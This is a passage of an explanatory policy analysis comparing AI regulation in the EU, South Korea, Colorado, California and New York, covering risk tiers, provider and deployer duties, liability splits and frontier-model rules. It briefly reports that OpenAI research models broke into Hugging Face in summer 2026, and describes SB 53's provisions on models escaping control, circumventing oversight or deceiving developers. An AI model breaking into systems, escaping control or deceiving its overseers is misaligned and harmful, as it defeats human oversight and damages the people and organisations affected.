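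The spam filter falls outside the high-risk tier because no entry in Annex III covers it. Its provider therefore doesn't need the exemption and has nothing to register. If the same company sold a filter that removed weak applications from a recruiter's inbox, Annex III would cover it as a hiring tool.

The chatbot is harder to place because it has no single purpose. Under its draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. That makes the whole system high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot sorting CVs. If the final guidelines keep this reading, the tier of a general assistant will depend on its marketing as well as its engineering, and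 a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk tier will have to tell customers clearly what not to do with it.

### When the provider never intended the use

Suppose that in 2028 a manager asks a general chatbot to rank forty CVs. The provider never intended the chatbot for hiring, but if it advertised the chatbot for any office task and did not rule out recruitment, then on the Commission's reading the chatbot was high-risk from the start. The provider would have had the duties that come with providing a high-risk system, and the employer would be its deployer.

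If the provider did rule out recruitment, clearly and consistently, the chatbot is outside the high-risk tier and the manager is using it for something other than its intended purpose. But under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

It is unclear whether the manager has done this. Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems, which suggests that it is meant for such cases. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider publishes, and a manager who types a prompt publishes nothing. The case would be clearer if the company had given all its recruiters a standard hiring prompt with written instructions, because it would then have given the chatbot a new purpose, much as a vendor does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article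 25, which may settle the question.

If the employer becomes the provider, it must meet the requirements for a system that it did not build and can't inspect. The omnibus generally requires the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, but not if that provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, as it did here. If the employer does not become the provider, nobody has high-risk duties, although the applicants face the same ranking as they would from a specialised tool. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect them.

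### What applies already

The Act takes effect in stages, and the omnibus changed several of the dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| August 2, 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | The two new bans, and the duty to mark synthetic content for systems on the market before August 2 |
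| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |

In early December 2026, the vendor of a ranking tool has no high-risk duties under the Act and will have none for another year. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. More than 110 European businesses joined a campaign for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The official reason for the delay is that the supporting material was late. In May 2023 the Commission requested technical standards to show companies how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

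Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A system counts as already on the market once the first unit of its model goes on sale, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, while those for private buyers have no such deadline. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working products, but it also gives established vendors an advantage over new ones and a reason to put off redesigns, even ones that would make their tools fairer.

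### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, a year and a day after its enactment, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Act's regulatory duties cover only high-impact AI, the safety of the most powerful models, and transparency for generative AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Unlike the EU's Act, it has no tier of banned practices.

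High-impact AI is Korea's nearest equivalent to the EU's high-risk tier, but Article 2 defines it by two conditions. The system must operate in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, or decisions like hiring and loan screening. It must also be capable of significantly affecting or endangering human life, physical safety or basic rights. The EU's Annex III contains only the first kind of condition, because EU legislators decided in advance that the listed uses are risky enough, subject to the four exemptions a provider can claim.

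In the EU, the ranking tool is high-risk whether it screens applicants for a national employer or for one summer job at a café. In Korea, the company can consider whether the tool's effect on applicants' rights is significant. This allows a more sensible result for the café but makes results less predictable for everyone else. The Korean act partly addresses this by letting a business ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact. The government can also add high-impact areas by decree.

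Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, writes that the statute offers "scant detail on the scope of obligations", and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the science ministry has to supply the technical requirements through decrees. The first decree took effect with the act. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing, advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in Korea. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines. Korea's tier therefore came into force almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due, but with little immediate threat of a penalty.

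### Lists of uses and the word "risk"

Article 3(2) of the EU's Act defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but classifying a system does not involve estimating either. A system on the Annex III list is high-risk however unlikely it is to harm anyone, unless it meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). If it meets one, it leaves the high-risk tier even if some risk remains, and the European Commission confirms that there is no separate assessment of how dangerous it is.

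A made-up example shows how far the tiers can depart from measured risk. Suppose a ranking tool handles 200 applicants a year and treats 1 in 100 of them unfairly, harming two people. Suppose also that a chatbot outside Annex III has a billion conversations a year and gives seriously damaging advice in one in a million of them, harming 1,000 people. If the harms are equally severe, the chatbot's expected harm is 500 times greater, but only the ranking tool counts as high-risk.

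Critics can therefore object that the lists are both too broad and too narrow, and the 2026 amendment supports both objections. Parliament and the Council accepted that the old definition of a safety component risked extending the high-risk tier further than the risks justified. They also had to add the ban on AI-generated intimate images, because systems that make such images had come into widespread use after the Act's adoption and Article 5 did not clearly prohibit them.

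Closing a gap like this can be slow. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a ninth area or a new ban requires legislation. The omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption, which IAPP describes as an expedited path.

The test break-ins of summer 2026 show a different gap, which new entries in Annex III would not close. The high-risk classification applies when a provider puts a system on the market or into service for an intended purpose, and a research model in an internal test has usually reached neither stage. The EU relies on separate rules for general-purpose models to deal with dangers from the model itself.

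The best argument for lists is legal certainty. A vendor can check Annex III before it writes any code, and its product is supposed to fall in the same tier in every member state. Calculating the risk of each system separately would require probabilities that nobody has for a new product. The company would also have to supply most of the figures, and it has an interest in finding that the risk is low. On this view, the tiers are rough judgements about whole classes of use, which legislators made once so that companies and courts would not have to make them thousands of times. This works well for an ordinary ranking tool, since there is little doubt about which tier it belongs in.

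The classification of borderline uses is less certain. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III runs to nearly 150 pages and arrived more than three months after the deadline of February 2, 2026. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Some of the examples are hard to tell apart. A tool that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, but one that returns profiles matching a recruiter's criteria is high-risk. A recruiter who searches the database for people with five years' experience may get much the same shortlist.

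There is little evidence on how many systems are high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under the draft Act. It found that 18 percent were high-risk and 42 percent were not, and could not decide about the remaining 40 percent. The high-risk share of that sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, compared with the Commission's earlier estimate of 5 to 15 percent. The sample was not representative, and the final text and the guidelines have since answered some of the questions that made systems hard to classify. But general chatbots make classification harder, because a provider can't settle the tier until it has decided which of the many possible uses to disclaim.

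## How duties and liability are divided between developers and deployers

A law that marks a use of AI as high-risk must also establish which company has to make the system safe and which one pays when it fails. For example, a retailer might buy a tool to rank applicants for shop jobs. The vendor that trained and tested the tool will never meet an applicant, and the retailer, which meets many of them, has never seen the training data. The EU and Colorado both split the duties between the company that develops a system and the one that uses it, and Colorado has now done so twice, with quite different results.

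### The EU's split for a high-risk system

Under the EU's AI Act the vendor is the provider, and most of its work comes before the first sale. *Obligations on providers*, a 2024 checklist from the law firm Taylor Wessing, begins with risk management, a continuous process under Article 9. The vendor of the ranking tool would work out how it could harm applicants, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce those risks and test whether the measures worked. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and representative, so a vendor whose CVs all come from one warehouse chain has a problem if it wants to sell to hospitals.

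The vendor must also write technical documentation, make the tool log its own operation, and give buyers instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Because human oversight depends partly on design, Article 14 requires the vendor to build the tool so that a person can interpret its output, stay alert to the habit of simply agreeing with it, and override or stop it. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list can't tell why someone came fortieth, and can only guess whether to override the tool.

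The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against all these requirements. For most uses on the Annex III list, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. The vendor of the ranking tool therefore doesn't need any authority's consent before selling it. Outside bodies carry out assessments mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need an outside assessment. Once the ranking tool is on sale, the vendor must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

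The retailer, as deployer, also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. An employer that uses such a system on its own staff must first inform the workers and their representatives. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool is dangerous even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

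Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment covers how often and for how long the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. A town council that ranks 50 job applicants a year must do this assessment, while a supermarket chain that ranks 50,000 normally doesn't have to. This difference is hard to defend from the applicants' side, though under Article 86 a rejected applicant can ask either employer to explain what part the system played in the decision.

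These rules all start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027. Many deployers seem unready for their own duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, written by an adviser who prepares companies for the Act, describes clients who read the long list of provider duties and conclude that compliance is the vendor's job.

### What the maker of the underlying model owes

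Few vendors train a large model from scratch. If a vendor builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model, the deployer, the vendor and the model's maker each hold part of the relevant knowledge, and a fourth business may too. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the supply chain into makers of foundation models, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators and deployers.

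The model's maker owes information to those who build on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the documentation must let a vendor understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet its own duties under the Act. Trade secrets stay protected. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents in more detail, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of the training data. The maker has to offer all this without being asked.

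The vendor of a ranking tool would probably also like to know whether the model rates the same CV differently when the name at the top is a woman's. Nothing on the list expressly covers that. The maker's test results belong in a separate file that regulators can ask to see, and Article 53 gives customers no express right to it. The vendor will have to run the test itself, which it can do without the model's weights by changing the names on a few thousand CVs and comparing the scores.

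Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is among the most capable. But Article 25(4) requires a vendor of a high-risk system to agree in writing with whoever supplies its models and components on what information and technical access the vendor will get. It exempts free, open-source components, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, these rules mean that a laboratory that posts a modest model's weights online doesn't have to give vendors the standard documentation, yet needs a written agreement with every vendor that downloads the weights for a high-risk product, including vendors it has never heard of. It's difficult to see how that would work, though the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms that could address the problem.

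A vendor that doesn't get the information can now complain to the European Commission, using a form published on July 31, 2026. The Commission promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A start-up would therefore have to identify itself to the Commission when accusing the company whose model its product depends on. Some will, but I expect many will prefer to switch models or keep quiet.

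### How a deployer becomes a provider

The EU's division would be easy to evade if it depended only on who sold the system first. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which another company takes over a provider's duties:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It gives some other system a new, high-risk purpose, as a manager who ranks CVs with a general chatbot may do.

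The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. Unless it had ruled out high-risk uses, it must still help the new provider, for instance by warning of known failures.

A "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a retailer whose tool passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department later uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider. The paper was written for a Brussels think tank, in a series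 that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support.

Each of the following changes is harder to classify on its own:

- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and the scores shift slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, through a settings screen that the vendor supplied.
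- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

Whether a change to the tool makes a customer a provider depends largely on what the vendor covered in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A vendor can pay more at the start to assess its tool for all jobs and a wide range of settings, which lets customers adjust it freely. If it saves money with a narrower assessment, customers may find that an ordinary change in the settings has made them providers.

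General-purpose systems have no such assessment to measure a change against. A company that licenses a chatbot and builds a recruiting tool around it is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company also becomes a provider if its HR staff rank applicants by hand and use its general assistant to summarise CVs, but a few of them also ask it to compare candidates' skills. He worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. AI agents make the question harder, because Article 25 depends on somebody having changed the system's purpose. If an agent with access to the company's files starts sorting applicants in the course of some other task, nobody has changed that purpose.

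Schnurr also describes a hospital where one vendor's system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another vendor's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor improves its model for elderly patients, a change it had planned for in its assessment. The alarm system, though unchanged, may then perform worse because it receives scores unlike those it was tested on. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so the rule on modifications does not cover the new risk.

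The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24, and a vendor that fine-tunes the model on CVs with 10^21 operations uses a thousandth of the threshold amount. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable class of models and a third of 10^23 for the rest. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

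The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third compute threshold. Compute is also the wrong measure in some cases, since removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little of it. The guidelines allow some flexibility, because their underlying principle is whether a modification significantly changes what the model can do or how dangerous it is. They call the one-third figure "indicative", although the Commission's FAQ treats it more like a fixed rule.

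The compute test applies only to duties for models, so a vendor that fine-tunes a model with 10^21 operations and sells it as a hiring tool is still the provider of a high-risk system. A retailer can also become such a provider without training any model.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado's first attempt, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, was closer to the European approach. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each high-risk system every year.

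None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but objected in his signing statement that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent. Legislators later moved its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump singled out the act in an executive order as a law that might force models to produce false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), then passed in two weeks. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14.

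| | 2024 act (repealed) | SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Developer | Documentation for deployers, a public statement, reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Documentation for deployers, notice of important updates |
| Deployer's internal checks | Risk programme, yearly impact assessments | Records only |
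| Before a decision | Notice | Notice, which can be a public posting |
| After an adverse decision | The main reasons, correction of data, an appeal | A description within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new act covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about work, housing, credit or a few other fields and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. The vendor must tell the retailer the tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses, the categories of data it was trained on, and how to monitor it and review its results. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to request details such as the tool's name, version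 and developer, and the kinds of personal data the tool used.

The applicant can correct factual errors in her data but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for review by a person who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the relevant evidence and does not defer to the tool by default. The retailer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It is therefore unclear whether a company that rejects 3,000 people for 20 jobs must review every case on request. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules that clarify this.

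There is a fairly strong case that the rewrite is clearer and less expensive to comply with. A duty of care is hard to obey when nobody agrees what careful use of a hiring tool means, and a small employer can post a notice much more easily than run a risk programme. Applicants keep most of the rights they would have noticed, and they gain a deadline and a proper definition of human review. The title of LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reflects this continuity.

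Colorado's new act no longer requires the work that might have found bias before anyone lost a job over it. A vendor must disclose "known" limitations and risks, so one that never tests its tool on women's CVs has nothing to disclose. The 2024 act would have given applicants the principal reasons for a decision, but the new one requires only a description of the decision and of the tool's part in it. Enforcement also looks weak. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time post.

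The rewrite did not end the dispute with Washington or xAI's lawsuit. In July, two months after Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination was repealed, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a federal proposal still singled out the ban. On October 8, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that xAI's case was continuing, enforcement was suspended, and a hearing on the attorney general's draft rules was due on October 26.

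xAI sued over the old act, so a court could find the case moot unless the company challenges the new one. xAI would have less to object to, because the new act drops the duty of care and exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its use policy forbids them.

### Who pays a 100,000 dollar award

SB 26-189 does not create a new right to sue. An applicant who believes that the tool discriminated against her has to bring her claim under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. Under section 6-1-1707, the court then divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Neither is liable for the other's share unless existing law already allows that.

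Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000. It finds the vendor 30 percent at fault, for training the tool on skewed data, and the retailer 70 percent, for ignoring repeated complaints about it. The vendor pays $30,000 and the retailer $70,000.

Suppose the contract between them had obliged the retailer to cover any damages the vendor owed. Without the new section, the retailer would have paid the full $100,000, and a vendor with such a contract would have had less reason to improve its data. Section 6-1-1707 makes the clause void, so each company bears the cost of its own conduct, though both can still buy insurance. The section also voids clauses that make a small vendor cover a big employer's mistakes.

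The result changes if the retailer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended. Suppose the vendor sold it only for matching existing staff to training courses, and the retailer used it to reject job applicants. The vendor is not liable under the section. The retailer would most likely owe the whole $100,000, because a company that isn't liable has no share of the fault. The wording does not quite settle this, and if a court still assigned 30 percent of the fault to the vendor, the applicant would receive only $70,000. The section preserves the retailer's liability for unintended uses, but it expressly mentions such uses only where the vendor had supplied the required documentation.

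| Situation | Vendor pays | Retailer pays | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use, fault split 30 to 70 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, with a contract shifting all damages to the retailer | $30,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, but the vendor is bankrupt and the retailer owes only its share | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Unintended use, on the likelier reading | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

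Vendors will want to define "intended" narrowly because so much money depends on the definition. The section limits this by also counting uses that the developer documented, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. A vendor that advertises automatic shortlisting can't make that use unintended by prohibiting it in its terms. If a use really is unintended and the vendor had supplied its documentation, the ban on indemnity clauses also doesn't apply, so the vendor could make the retailer pay the vendor's legal costs.

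### Product liability in Europe and in Congress

European lawmakers have tried hardest to avoid the situation in the third row of the table. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable, the directive makes them jointly responsible.

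An insulin pump might overdose a patient because of a flaw in an AI component from another company. If she suffers €100,000 of damage and the component's maker is 30 percent to blame, she can still collect the full sum from either company, and the two then settle the shares between themselves. If one of them is bankrupt, the other bears the loss. A clinic that only uses the pump is not normally liable under the directive, though a company that substantially modifies a product can be. The website Agent Liability EU is therefore too broad about deployers when it states that a claimant can recover from any party in the chain.

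The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

None of this helps the rejected job applicant, because the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost wages on their own. The AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, might have helped her. It would have let claimants ask a court for evidence about high-risk systems, and courts would sometimes have had to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would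 withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The applicant is left with Europe's equality laws, which offer some help. Once she produces facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But she must first obtain those facts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German firm had rejected twice, had no right to know whether the firm had hired someone else. The court added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence against the employer. The AI Act's right to an explanation should improve the applicant's position somewhat after 2027.

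In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and it remains a proposal. It would place most of the liability on developers, on grounds that include defective design and failure to warn. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it might cover a biased hiring tool, which the EU directive does not. It would also stop developers from using contracts to avoid liability unreasonably. Colorado has a narrower ban that applies only to discrimination claims.

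### What each company knows and what contracts do with it

The EU and Colorado both give duties to the company that controls the relevant stage, which seems right, but some failures become visible only when someone combines what the two companies know. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a retailer that uses a vendor's hiring tool. The vendor has tested the tool at a cut-off score of 50, where 60 men and 57 women pass. The women's pass rate is 95 percent of the men's, so the tool looks fine under American agencies' rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign. But the retailer has few vacancies and sets the cut-off at 80. Now 20 men and 12 women pass, and the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's.

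The vendor doesn't know which cut-off the retailer chose. The retailer can count how many women pass, but can't tell whether the cause is the training data, the scoring or the applicants themselves. The EU's rules deal with this reasonably well, at least on paper. The vendor must give deployers instructions, and deployers must monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents back to the vendor. Colorado's act requires information to pass only from vendor to deployer. A vendor with 500 customers there could keep selling a tool that fails at high cut-offs, because none of them has to report the problem.

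Contracts can fill such gaps, but the stronger company usually writes them. A start-up that builds on a leading laboratory's model will mostly accept the standard terms. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement specifying what help the supplier gives, but doesn't fix what the supplier may charge for it. The Product Liability Directive stops companies from contracting out of their liability to the victim, but lets them negotiate most of the question of who finally pays. Its one allowance for weaker companies is that a small software maker can get a manufacturer to agree in advance not to pursue it for its share.

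Colorado's ban on indemnity clauses is the firmest protection of the three, though a vendor can still raise its price to cover the expected cost. If it expects to pay $30,000 in one in every hundred contracts, it can add $300 to each. That is less troubling than an indemnity because the vendor sets the price before anyone knows whether its tool discriminates. A vendor that improves its data therefore keeps the savings, and one that doesn't has to charge more than its competitors.

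## Rules for the most capable models and the companies that build them

The EU's high-risk tier and Colorado's act base duties on a system's purpose, such as ranking job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the EU, California and New York have added duties for developers of the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models.

One reason to regulate developers is that a developer can repair a dangerous flaw in its model once, whereas 2,000 vendors building on that model would each have to find the flaw and work around it. Another is that some of the worst dangers are not tied to a particular use. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is as dangerous inside a maths-tutoring app as inside a program for laboratories, but no list of high-risk uses would include the tutoring app for that reason.

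Since the break-ins of summer 2026, it has been harder for critics to call these dangers speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, says that once-hypothetical risks are now "serious, documented concerns".

### How models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted systems by use and had no rules for models. If a small firm had turned another company's general text generator into a hiring tool, which the draft classed as high-risk, the small firm would have taken on all the duties and the company that sold the generator none. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the member states proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which it called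 "foundation models".

France, Germany and Italy then resisted, arguing in November 2023 that the Act should regulate applications and leave model makers to codes of conduct, much as Perault later argued in the United States. France had a promising AI start-up in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha. In December 2023 the negotiators settled on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most capable.

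The light duties are mainly documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The heavier ones apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

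Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also accept deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it meets Article 55 in some other way.

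For the first year, the AI Office could do little to a developer that ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

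These duties apply only when a developer places a model on the EU market. The research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was for OpenAI's internal use. The Act's rules for models therefore probably didn't cover it, unless it counts as an early version of something OpenAI later sold.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have gone further than the EU in some respects. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, before training a model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol and build a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would also have required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026, according to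 its digest as reproduced by LegiPlex. The attorney general could have sued developers for penalties tied to the cost of training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message gave two main reasons, which are in some tension. The first was that a law confined to the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The second was that the bill would have put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

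Only the second reason is an argument for regulating use. If a small model can be dangerous in anyone's hands, that is a reason to regulate more developers, selected by what their models can do. Newsom also agreed in the message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do instead.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which developers publish what they do about safety, outsiders check it, and the state collects reports of what goes wrong. The report argued that strict rules written too early may be useless, while waiting for proof may leave the state unprepared. A law that produces evidence lets the state start regulating without first settling how large the risk is.

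### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and takes no more account of where a customer uses the model than SB 1047 did, so it does not really address either of his objections to the earlier bill. The duties it imposes differ from SB 1047's. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

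The law has applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. One whose annual revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer and has more to do. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, counts four main duties:

1. A large developer publishes a safety framework, which it must then follow and review every year.
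2. Any frontier developer publishes a report on a new model no later than the day it releases it, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer adds a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk.
3. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months.
4. Any frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, and tells an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

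California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer's safety framework must cover internal use as well as release, including the danger of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The EU's rules mostly do not cover internal use.

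Developers may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the public, and large developers must let them report anonymously within the company. Only the attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model has duties but faces no fine under the act for ignoring them.

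SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers stolen model weights and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report on the incident, which OpenAI called unprecedented, unless the models deceived OpenAI in the process.

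### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of the text with language from California's law, which they did in early 2026. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

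New York's RAISE Act kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. The act, which applies from January 1, 2027, also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, oversee large developers and write further rules. The office could matter more than the deadline because it can adjust the details without a new statute. Singer and colleagues count Illinois as another state with a framework inspired by SB 53.

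| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
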